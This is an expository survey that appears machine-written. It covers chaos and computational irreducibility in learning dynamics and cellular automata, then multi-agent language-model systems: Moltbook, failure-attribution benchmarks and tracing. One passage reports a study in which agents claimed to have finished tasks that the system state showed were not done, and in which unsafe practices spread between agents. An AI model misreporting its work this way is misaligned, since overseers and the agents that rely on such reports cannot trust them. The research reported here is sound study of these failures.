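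Multiplicative weights produces this alternation if drivers cut a road's weight by just under 10% for every minute it takes. If they cut it by less than about 8%, traffic settles at 60%. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved that much faster learning leads to chaos in games of this type when the two options have different costs. The average share and each option's average cost still approach their equilibrium values, but the average cost to the population is higher than in equilibrium. In their simulations, chaos sometimes had a lower cost than a regular cycle.

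These fast learners do not have the no-regret guarantee, because it requires learning rates that shrink over time. In this type of game, no-regret players would be close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every round, as well as on average. An observer has to know how quickly the software learns before relying on the guarantee.

### Whether deployed systems resemble these games

Hartline points out that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use algorithms, some of which the marketplaces provide. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* lists proofs of chaos in models of competing producers, auctions and transaction fees. But nobody appears to have measured a Lyapunov exponent in a deployed market of learning algorithms. Ordinary noise, changing demand and staff who override prices could all look like chaos from outside.

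Experiments with people show that learners can fail to settle even in a simple game. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) found that groups of people in a laboratory kept cycling through the three moves instead of choosing them at random, though the cycling was not chaotic.

Sato and colleagues argue that regular cycles should not last between capable players, because either player could predict the other's next move and exploit it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or behave chaotically. If they are right, better software could make a market harder to predict. Designers have some choice, since Milionis and colleagues cite several algorithms that provably converge in zero-sum games, but most markets are not zero-sum.

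A marketplace that runs its sellers' pricing software could test for chaos. It would make two copies of the whole system, change one stored probability in one copy by a millionth, and run both with the same customers and random numbers. If the difference between the copies grew by a steady percentage each round until their prices no longer resembled each other, the growth rate would give the Lyapunov exponent. The marketplace could then use the exponent to estimate how many rounds ahead a forecast could be useful.

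## Computational irreducibility and other formal limits on prediction

Perfect data would remove the limits that chaos puts on forecasts, but predicting weakly emergent behaviour would still require simulating it. The related term *computational irreducibility* means that no method can find a process's outcome with substantially less work than running the process.

### Two rules for a row of cells

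The standard examples are *cellular automata*, in which many cells update at the same time by the same rule. The Game of Life is one that runs on a grid. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Two of them are

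Rule 90: new value = left XOR right

Rule 30: new value = left XOR (own OR right),

where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. Both patterns below start from a single 1 in a row of zeros.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut, because XOR is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. Imagine routes that leave the first cell and move one place left or right at each step. A cell is 1 after *n* steps if an odd number of routes end there, and 0 otherwise. The number of routes with *k* moves to the right is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*), so

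value at position 2*k* − *n* after *n* steps = C(*n*, *k*) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2.

Checking whether C(*n*, *k*) is odd is also quick. When *n* and *k* are written as sums of different powers of two, the coefficient is odd if every power in the sum for *k* is also in the sum for *n*, and even otherwise. One million is 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64. Since 64 is in this sum, the cell with *k* = 64, which is 999,872 places to the left of the start, is 1 after a million steps. Finding this by running the automaton would take about a trillion cell updates.

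The shortcut works from any starting row. XOR fails the superposition test with ordinary addition but passes when XOR replaces addition in the test. The pattern from several 1s is therefore the XOR of the patterns from each 1 alone. Rule 30 fails this version of the test because it includes an OR operation.

### The search for a pattern in Rule 30

Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for Rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about its centre column, the successive values of the cell that starts as 1. The questions are whether the column ever begins to repeat, whether half its values are 1 in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th value takes at least on the order of *n* steps. Direct simulation takes about *n*² steps.

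The column does not begin to repeat within its first billion values, of which 500,025,038 are 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wolfram also describes a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps the same value for at least a million.

The first question was still open in September 2026, when *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) ruled out one kind of repetition. If a starting row contains at least one 1 but only finitely many, no column under Rule 30 ever settles permanently on one value. If all the 1s are within *w* cells of the centre, the centre cell can keep its first value for at most *w* + 2 rows, counting the starting row. Rule 90 has no such limit: from the starting pattern 101, its centre cell stays at 0 forever, while under Rule 30 the same cell becomes 1 at the third step.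 The result does not rule out a column that eventually alternates between 0 and 1 or repeats over a longer period.

*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) excludes some very simple shortcuts, though it also leaves all three questions unanswered. A machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of *n*, starting from the last, needs at least 8,191 states to give the *n*th value of the centre column. The test for Rule 90 needs only two states, since it compares the digits of *n* and *k* one pair at a time.

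Averages over many starting rows are much easier to find. According to *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026), if coin tosses set the starting row, Rule 30's centre cell is 1 with probability exactly one half at every step. The paper's proof uses a lemma that is false as stated, but the result is correct. Flipping the starting cell *n* places to the left of the centre always flips the centre cell after *n* steps, so exactly half of the possible starting rows give a 1. This average does not determine the centre cell's values when the starting row contains a single 1.

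### What counts as a shortcut

In the 1980s, Wolfram conjectured that for most systems, the only way to know the state after *n* steps is to go through all *n* steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, found this idea appealing but too imprecise to use as a definition.

Taken literally, the claim that a program must compute all of Rule 30's earlier rows to reach row *n* is false. A program could run Rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back in the last row. It would avoid almost all of Rule 30's own rows without saving any work. A definition of irreducibility based on speed alone also needs care. For any one value of *n*, the fastest program just prints the answer, so the definition must concern a single program that works for every *n*. It should also ignore constant factors, since anyone can gain those by buying a faster computer.

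Zwirn and Delahaye's solution is to allow programs that stay close to the original path. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, later revised the details. Let *T*(*n*) be the time that the fastest program takes to find the *n*th state. A program *approximates* a simulation if it meets two conditions:

- On its way to the *n*th state, it produces a series of intermediate results, one for each earlier state and in the same order.
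- A second program can convert each result into the corresponding state, and the time it needs for the *i*th is at most a fixed multiple of *T*(*i*)/*i*, the average time per step.

A process is computationally irreducible if every program that can find its *n*th state, for every *n*, works by approximating a simulation of the process. For example, a program that simulates the process with its digits swapped counts as an approximation, because converting a row to the original only requires swapping its digits back.

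The 2011 version required conversions to be much faster than an average step. That was too strict for automata such as Rule 30, because writing out a row of 2*n* + 1 cells may already take about as long as an average step.

Therefore, no program can find the states of an irreducible process much faster than simulation. Any program that finds the *n*th state can be turned into a simulation by converting each of its intermediate results into the corresponding state, so that it lists every state in order. The conversions add at most a fixed multiple of the original running time, so the original program is at most a constant factor faster than simulation.

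Zwirn also distinguishes processes that have no shortcut for any step *n* from those that have none for infinitely many *n*. If a system outputs 1 at every even step and follows an irreducible process at the odd steps, anyone can predict half of its outputs.

The fly book's price is not irreducible, since repeated squaring gives 1.268⁵² in seven multiplications instead of 51.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process is irreducible. Their candidates include Rule 30 and the sequence of prime numbers. Even the third prize question about Rule 30 concerns a much weaker claim than irreducibility. A method that took *n*^1.5 steps would find the millionth value about a thousand times faster than simulation but would not answer that question.

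More is known about all programs taken together. A *Turing machine* is a model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of instructions. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no one can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor that grows like the square of log *n*. So no general method can predict the output of every program much faster than running it, although some programs, such as one that runs Rule 90, may have shortcuts.

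### Four different obstacles

People often use "unpredictable" for several problems that have different remedies.

| Obstacle | What prevents the forecast | Would a faster computer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small errors in the starting data grow | No |
| Irreducibility | No method is much quicker than running the process | Yes, by running the process sooner |
| Undecidability | No algorithm answers the question correctly in every case | No |
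| Intractability | Every known algorithm takes too long on large cases | Only for slightly larger cases |

A system can have one of these problems without another. Under Rule 90, one wrong cell in the starting row can change cells up to *n* places away after *n* steps. A forecaster therefore needs accurate data about a wide region, but can still use the shortcut. When Rule 30 starts from a single 1, the forecaster knows the starting row exactly but has no known shortcut.

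The best-known undecidable question is whether a given Turing machine will ever stop. Alan Turing's argument, restated in terms of programs, starts by assuming that a program H could always determine whether another program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it stops if H predicts that it will run forever, and runs forever if H predicts that it will stop. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

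If a machine stops, running it for long enough will show this. The difficulty is confirming that a machine still running after a billion steps will never stop. The undecidability of the halting problem still allows people to settle individual cases. For example, no general method can decide whether a pattern in the Game of Life will survive forever, but running the R-pentomino for 1,103 steps was enough to determine its long-term behavior.

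Intractable questions have an algorithm that always works but may take far too long. Condrey cites Green's 1987 theorem about running a cellular automaton backwards, which concerns whether any starting row could have produced a given pattern of *K* cells after *K* steps. Green proved that this question is *NP-complete* for some rule that depends only on a cell's nearest neighbours. A proposed starting row is quick to check, but a fast method for answering the question would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

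Running the rule forwards is easy here, since a computer can run *K* cells for *K* steps in an instant. But the result depends on 3*K* starting cells, so an investigator working backwards from a pattern of 30 cells faces 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible starts, even with only two values per cell. Attribution can therefore be much harder than prediction, even if the investigator knows the rule exactly. A record of the earlier states would avoid this problem.

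Prediction can also become intractable when the question has no time limit, such as whether a network will ever reach a particular state. A deterministic network of *n* on/off units has 2ⁿ possible states, so it must start repeating itself within 2ⁿ steps, and an analyst can always find the answer by running it that long. When Wolfram ran Rule 30 on rings of up to 47 cells, the number of steps before the pattern repeated grew roughly as 2^(0.63*n*). If that growth continued, a computer running a billion steps a second would take about three seconds to complete a cycle on a ring of 50 cells, and about 290 years on a ring of 100.

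A fast general method for answering such questions probably does not exist. A network of simple units can imitate a Turing machine with a limited tape, using a small group of units for each place on the tape. A fast method for networks would therefore give a fast solution to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. Computer scientists call such questions *PSPACE-complete*. Most expect that no fast solution exists, but nobody has proved this.

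### Learners that can imitate any computer

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that two players who follow replicator dynamics can simulate a universal Turing machine when they share a suitable table of payoffs and start with the same probabilities. A system that can simulate a universal Turing machine is called *Turing-complete*.

The proof begins with a system of equations that Cardona and colleagues built for research on fluids. The system simulates a universal Turing machine. Its 18 variables define a point that always stays on the surface of a sphere, and the machine's starting tape determines where the point starts. For each possible output, there is a region that the point enters if and only if the machine stops with that output.

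Andrade and colleagues turn these equations into a game in three steps:

1. They extend the equations to points off the sphere, in such a way that every path moves towards it.
2. They shift the whole system so that all 18 variables stay positive, which the next step requires.
3. They convert the equations into a game with the method from their earlier work on the Lorenz system.

The first equations are already polynomials, so the conversion is exact. A path in the game therefore enters the corresponding region if and only if the machine stops with that output.

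No algorithm can always determine whether the players' probabilities will ever enter a given region, even if the payoffs, the learning rule and the starting probabilities are known. Such an algorithm could also determine whether any given Turing machine halts, which is impossible. This is true of replicator dynamics even though it is a no-regret method, with the usual guarantee about average results.

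Andrade and colleagues also conclude that it is undecidable whether learners will converge to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of whether they will reach a given region. That conclusion needs further argument, since a special case of an undecidable question can be decidable, and the regions in the proof represent a machine's outputs, which need not be equilibria.

The game in the proof may also need as many as about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions, compared with three in rock-paper-scissors, though Andrade and colleagues think this upper bound is probably far too high. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect undecidable questions in a market with 50 possible prices, but it does not rule them out.

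Multiplicative weights updates in separate steps, as software does, and follows nearly the same path as replicator dynamics if those steps are small. With a learning rate of 0.01, one update puts each probability at most about 0.02 away from the continuous path. But the bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of updates, so a longer computation needs smaller steps.

Andrade and colleagues proved only a bounded result for multiplicative weights. For any limit *k*, some learning rate lets the algorithm simulate every Turing machine whose outcome is settled within *k* steps. This does not imply undecidability, because an analyst could determine the outcome by running the machine for *k* steps. They left open whether multiplicative weights is Turing complete with no time limit.

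### Finite memory, noise and deadlines

A Turing machine's tape has no fixed length, but the game has a fixed number of probabilities, so representing a longer tape requires more digits in those probabilities. For example, a tape with the digits 3, 1 and 4 could become the number 0.314, and a thousand-digit tape would need a thousand decimal places. A random disturbance of one part in a million could change everything from about the sixth digit onwards. Real markets have much larger disturbances, such as customers arriving at random, so a market is very unlikely to carry out a long computation of this kind by accident.

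Software also rounds its numbers. If a program stores 11 probabilities in 64 bits each, it has at most about 10²¹² states, so every question about its future is decidable in principle. Some of these questions could still be intractable, since no computer could run through that many states.

Most practical questions have a deadline, which makes them easier to answer. A marketplace may want to know whether prices will double within 30 days. If its sellers reprice once a minute, that is 43,200 steps, and a computer can usually simulate that many steps of a simple rule in well under a second. Irreducibility would not prevent this forecast, because it limits how many steps an analyst can skip, not how quickly a computer can run them. Unknown pricing rules, unpredictable demand or chaos would be bigger obstacles. A simulation has much less time to get ahead of trading programs that respond within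 millionths of a second.

Researchers can also fail to find a shortcut because they chose poor variables. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues redescribed a game with a known shortcut in an equivalent form that made it look irreducible. He also notes that some automata that look irreducible have predictable large-scale properties, although Rule 30 seems to resist prediction even at that scale.

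Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that if the process leading from neurons to consciousness is irreducible, nobody will be able to understand consciousness. They reach this conclusion by equating understanding with the ability to predict the final state, or at least anticipate it intuitively. But people can explain a good deal about Rule 30 without this ability. They can trace any cell's value back through the cells that determined it, and they know that a change cannot spread faster than one cell per step. Wolfram also found that the left side of the pattern is orderly, with values repeating along its diagonals. Over about the first 100,000 steps, the boundary between this region and the disorderly one moved left by an average of 0.252 cells per step.

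The theorems are most relevant to someone who wants a guarantee that covers every possible program. No test can correctly determine, for every set of pricing programs with unlimited memory, whether they will ever charge more than $1,000. But if a marketplace rejects every price above $1,000, its operator knows that they won't, without reading any of the programs.

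## Populations of language-model agents

A marketplace can cap prices without reading any seller's program because a price is a single number. Agents built on language models mostly affect each other through text, and no such simple rule separates harmless messages from harmful ones.

### What is new about these components

Profnath's rule turned one number into another, whereas a language-model agent accepts any text, and its reply may contain a fact, a mistake, a request or an instruction. An engineer therefore can't list in advance all the inputs that would change the agent's behaviour.

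Many agents also keep notes between tasks, so a false statement that one agent writes down can spoil another's work days later. Agents with tools can run programs, send emails and edit files. This lets them interfere with each other without exchanging messages, for example if one deletes a file that another needs.

Agents with different owners often run on the same underlying model, and may then make the same mistakes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to find the faulty steps in records of failed tasks. Repeated runs of one model disagreed much less than runs of different models did. On one set of records, three runs of the best single model scored 0.44, while one run each of three different models scored up to 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match with human experts. The gain is modest, and the models were diagnosing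 other systems' failures, not interacting with each other.

Correlated errors limit what an owner gains by adding agents. If each agent's estimate has an error variance of 1 and any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*.

With no correlation, 100 agents reduce the variance to 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.505, about the same as two independent agents.

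Some researchers have started to classify what could go wrong when agents interact. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) worked through two invented scenarios, about a smart electricity grid and a welfare system. They describe five patterns: herding among trading agents, tacit collusion, chaotic markets, communication that develops among the agents, and implicit social scoring. They consider a broader catalogue of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues the closest earlier work. Scenarios help identify possible risks, but they don't show how likely those risks are. Programs much simpler than language models can also produce the first three patterns.

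### A preference that no agent has

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether a population of agents can develop a bias that its members lack. According to *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, small populations of agents played a *naming game*. In each round, two randomly selected agents independently chose a word from a short list. They received a reward if the words matched and a penalty if they didn't. Although the agents met only in pairs, repeated rounds led the whole population to agree on one word, sometimes one that an individual agent was unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*.

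An invented version of the game shows one way this can happen. Suppose a new agent picks word A 30% of the time and word B otherwise, so of 100 agents, 30 start with A and 70 with B. When two agents' words don't match, the one that used B switches with probability 0.6 and the one that used A with probability 0.5. A gains a user in 30% of mismatches, when only the agent that used B switches, and loses one in 20%, when only the agent that used A switches. Otherwise, the totals stay the same.

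A therefore gains three users for every two it loses, and it takes over the population more than 99.99% of the time. With 10 agents, of whom 3 start with A, it takes over only about 72% of the time. The bias in how agents respond to a mismatch is the same in both cases, but it has more rounds to accumulate in a larger population.

An engineer who tested one new agent would correctly find that it prefers B but then predict the wrong outcome for the population. Testing how the agent responds to a mismatch would reveal the problem, so testing a single agent can be enough if the tester knows which situation to test. This is feasible in a game with two words, but agents that exchange open-ended text can put each other in far more situations than anyone could test.

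### Moltbook

The largest population of agents that researchers have been able to observe is on Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and communities for different topics, but only AI agents are supposed to take part. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that activates an agent at regular intervals to carry out a checklist.

Within days of Moltbook's launch, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos about the obsolescence of humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

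De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed the forum's activity up to 6 October 2026, including nearly 4.2 million posts by about 185,000 active agents. They found many of the patterns seen on human platforms. A few posts attract a large share of the comments, and the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets them at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post.

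De Marzo and colleagues also found that upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments on Reddit, but only as that number to the power of 0.79 on Moltbook. A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. The researchers tested four explanations, including more downvotes in large discussions and the reputation of the author, and rejected all of them. A general reluctance to upvote can't explain the pattern either, because it would reduce upvotes by the same proportion in small and large discussions.

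Studies of individual exchanges on Moltbook find less human-like behavior. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports that in the platform's first three and a half days, 93.5% of comments received no reply and 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 40 days and reports that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40% of their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions on Moltbook were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60% on human platforms.

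Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies looked at different discussions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of conversations were flat, meaning that no comment received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues found that 13.2% were flat, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments, which have more chances for a reply.

Agents could also show these human-like regularities without conversing. If a reply counts as a link between two agents, a typical pair in Holtz's data was about three links apart, as in many human social networks. But Holtz points out that short paths and very unequal activity appear in many networks that aren't social. Agents could produce this inequality by commenting on whatever is already popular, like the listeners who chose between two equally good songs, without ever reading each other's replies.

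### Interaction, instructions or people

Agents can behave alike because they influence each other, because they follow the same instructions, or because people tell them what to do. Only the first would be collective behaviour emerging from interaction.

Moltbook's agents fetch an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes by default and carry out its steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site's files to identify six changes in 40 days. Hard limits, such as a maximum posting rate, changed the agents' behaviour immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. When the site redesigned the checklist in March, daily posts halved.

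If thousands of agents received the same file and changed their habits on the same day, an observer might think that a new custom had spread among them. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after each change to the file, so other events may have contributed to the differences. Moltbook could get better evidence by sending a new file to a random half of the agents.

Human influence is harder to detect. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and the site had no way to verify that an agent was acting on its own. Li also found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments in the first two weeks, until the platform intervened.

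To separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting, Li measured how regularly each one posted. The *coefficient of variation* is the standard deviation of the times between posts divided by their average, so an agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (a coefficient below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (above 1). None of six viral phenomena started with a clearly autonomous agent. Four came from accounts with irregular timing, the platform's design had encouraged another, and the evidence for the last was mixed.

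The first figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake on schedule without posting every time. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts one in every ten times it wakes would have a coefficient of 0.95 without any human involvement, and only agents that post more than three-quarters of the times they wake would fall below 0.5. This doesn't explain coefficients above 1, but an agent could reach them if it found more to post about on some days than on others.

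Li checked the method mainly against a shutdown of about 44 hours, after which agents with irregular timing returned first. But every agent needed its owner to log it in again, so the early return is good evidence that these agents had attentive owners and weaker evidence that the owners were deciding what the agents posted.

De Marzo and colleagues argue that there is too much activity for people to be directing each interaction. This is a reasonable defence of their averages, but a single person could still have started the religion, and stories like this are what persuaded people that something remarkable had emerged. An observer can therefore predict how quickly comments on a typical post will tail off, but cannot tell whether an agent or its owner was responsible for any particular post.

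### Finding the agent responsible for a failure

Attribution is also difficult in teams of a few agents that work on one task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 such systems. They call an agent's mistake a *decisive error* if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failed run into a success. When a run has several decisive errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

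Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, and settled these by discussion. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify the same agents and steps by reading the whole record at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. At best, the models identified the correct agent in 53.5% of cases and the correct step in 14.2%.

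The scores are low partly because the records contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. If an agent gives a wrong answer, the reader can't tell whether it misunderstood good information or correctly used bad information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that the missing inputs made reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, then removed parts of the records to see how much each part mattered.

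| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task, settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Letting the method rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy at choosing the right step to 33%. Better records thus help a great deal, but the method was still wrong about two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues compared models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so more recent models may do better.

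### Whether one step is responsible

The experts who labeled Who&When had to agree on one answer for each failure. MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, keeps the disagreements. Three experts independently reviewed 289 records and marked every step they thought had led to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 56.1% were marked by only one, 27.8% by two, and 16.2% by all three.

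Many failures have no single responsible step, according to In and colleagues. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it is acceptable to start by writing code, so the two blame different steps even though neither has misread the record.

The two earlier benchmarks can also attribute the same failure to different agents. Suppose a research agent invents a fact at step 3, and a checking agent approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would have saved the task. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the research agent is responsible because its error came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the checking agent is responsible because the system could still have recovered until that agent failed to catch the error. Each rule gives a definite answer, but the choice between them depends on what we expect of the two agents, and a more complete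 record would not settle it.

Experts may agree more when they have a definite rule to follow. Before any discussion, Chen and colleagues' experts reached an agreement of 0.64 on the responsible step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This can't be compared directly with the MP-Bench percentages, but it suggests that some of the disagreement in MP-Bench arose because each expert could choose their own standard. Experts may also have differed in how many minor mistakes they marked. A strict expert and a lenient one could agree about the worst step and still disagree about most of the others. The 56.1% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that failures lack a main cause.

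In and colleagues also argue that language models looked bad at attribution mainly because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. MP-Bench instead compares a model's ranking of the steps with the experts' ranking. On hand-built systems, the best single model scored 0.44 and random guessing scored 0.13. The models are clearly better than chance, but this score gives partial credit, so it doesn't show that the 14.2% on Who&When was misleading. Chen and colleagues' results test the claim better, because their experts followed a definite rule and the models still missed most of the steps.

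Both explanations are therefore partly right, because the methods are poor and some failures have no single responsible step. A developer could find out which applies to a particular failure by correcting one step at a time and rerunning the rest of the task. Because agents can act differently on each run, the developer would need perhaps 20 reruns for each correction. If the system normally succeeds once in 20 attempts, and correcting step 3 raises this to 18 in 20 while no other correction helps, step 3 is responsible. If correcting either step 3 or step 5 alone has the same effect, a better method of analysis won't find a single responsible step.

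This may not matter to a developer who wants to repair the system, since fixing either step would work. It matters much more if two companies own the agents and a customer wants compensation.

### Tracing and what builders want from it

A developer can rerun a task only if the system has kept a sufficiently detailed *trace*, a record of what each agent received, wrote and did. A record of the messages alone is not enough. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, files and lasting memory. In several of its eleven case studies, agents reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted this. If a second agent relied on such a report, its reasoning could look faultless, and only a record of the files and tool results would reveal the problem. The paper also describes unsafe practices spreading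 from one agent to another. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

Traces can also be too long for people to analyze without help from AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three outside investigators spent six days at the company and about $400,000 in credits for running AI models, but they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

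People who build these systems want different things from transparency. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 builders at one large technology organisation. One wanted to know at every moment what information an agent had when it made a decision, because that was where errors could enter. Others thought a summary of how the system works or a clear statement of what it can't do would serve ordinary users better. Builders concerned with regulation wanted to trace how agents had used data.

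Several of the builders saw tracing as something to consult after a failure. One said that people usually don't care about transparency "until it is relevant for them". Another described the catch-22 of the paper's title, in which organisations need transparency to trust a system in the long run but don't ask for it until someone has convinced them that the system works.

Thirteen people from one organisation are too few to represent the industry. If their experience is common, many systems will lack a good trace when they first fail seriously, and developers can't record afterwards what an agent received. Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should build in oversight from the start, covering everything from setting an agent's goals to evaluating its results.

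Rerunning a conversation between agents is much easier when one organisation runs all of them. Moltbook has its agents' posts, but their memories and private instructions are on their owners' computers. To rerun a conversation between 50 of these agents, an investigator might need the cooperation of 50 owners and access to the same model versions, some of which the providers may have withdrawn.

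## Laws of collective behaviour as a substitute for knowing each algorithm

An investigator who cannot get the memories and private instructions of 50 agents may still be able to predict what they will do as a group. In the same way, physicists can predict that squeezing a litre of air into half the space at the same temperature doubles its pressure, without tracking any of its roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. The gas law they use is a *macro-level theory*, a law that relates aggregate quantities without describing the individual components.

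Such laws are reliable partly because individual differences average out. If each of *N* traders independently buys or sells with equal probability, the share of buyers typically differs from 50% by about 50/√*N* percentage points. The difference is about 5 points for 100 traders, but less than a billionth of a point for as many traders as there are molecules in a litre of air. Populations of algorithms are far smaller, and their members react to each other, so researchers have to show case by case that a useful law exists.

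### Exact laws for blocks of cells

*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, such as averages over groups. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tried it on the 256 simplest cellular automata, the family that includes rules 30 and 90. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells, gave each block a label, and looked for a new rule that works on the labels alone. The new rule has to satisfy

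P(*f*^(*Nt*)(*a*)) = *g*^*t*(P(*a*)),

where *a* is the starting row, *f* is the original rule, P turns blocks into labels and *g* is the new rule. In other words, running the automaton and then labelling the blocks must give the same result as labelling first and running the new rule.

Rule 146 shows how this can succeed. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours are 001, 100 or 111, and otherwise becomes 0. The pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and labelled a block 1 if all its cells were 1, and 0 otherwise.

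Three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row. If the leftmost of the three came from 001, the middle one would have to come from a triple starting with 01, which always gives 0. If the leftmost came from 100, the rightmost would have to come from a triple starting with 01. By the same argument, five 1s must come from seven, and seven from nine. After three steps, therefore, a block is all 1s exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start. The blocks thus follow rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

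Under Rule 128, an analyst can find out whether a block will be all 1s after 300 steps just by checking whether the 603 cells centred on it all start as 1. This forecast is exact, but it soon becomes uninformative. If coin tosses set the starting row, a block has a 1 in 8 chance of being all 1s at the start and a 1 in 512 chance three steps later. The answer is soon "no" for almost every block, while the detailed pattern keeps changing. Altering one cell can change that pattern over an ever wider region without changing any block's label.

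Other labels keep more of the information people want. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves right if the next place is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld labelled each pair of places by the number of cars in it and found an exact rule for these labels that shows where the traffic jams are.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser rule for 240 of the 256 automata. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 swapped. They suspect that limited computing power kept them from finding coarser rules for these. There are 65,534 useful ways to label blocks of four cells with two labels, and more than four billion for blocks of five. They argue that almost every automaton has a coarser description at a large enough scale.

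Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* concludes that an irreducible system can still be predictable for coarse enough questions. It counts any automaton that can imitate every computer as irreducible, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's. Only rule 110 was known to meet it among the 256 elementary automata. Rule 110 becomes predictable when each block of five cells is labelled 1 if it reads 01010 and 0 otherwise. The rule never produces 01010, so every label is 0 after the starting state.

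The other example runs rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells, with no coupling, and ignores rule 110. Both examples are valid, so irreducibility does not rule out a law for aggregates, but they don't make it likely that the aggregate a regulator cares about will have one.

### The majority force

Researchers cannot derive a law for language-model agents from a table of eight cases, so they measure how the agents respond. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia did this in a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Their preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

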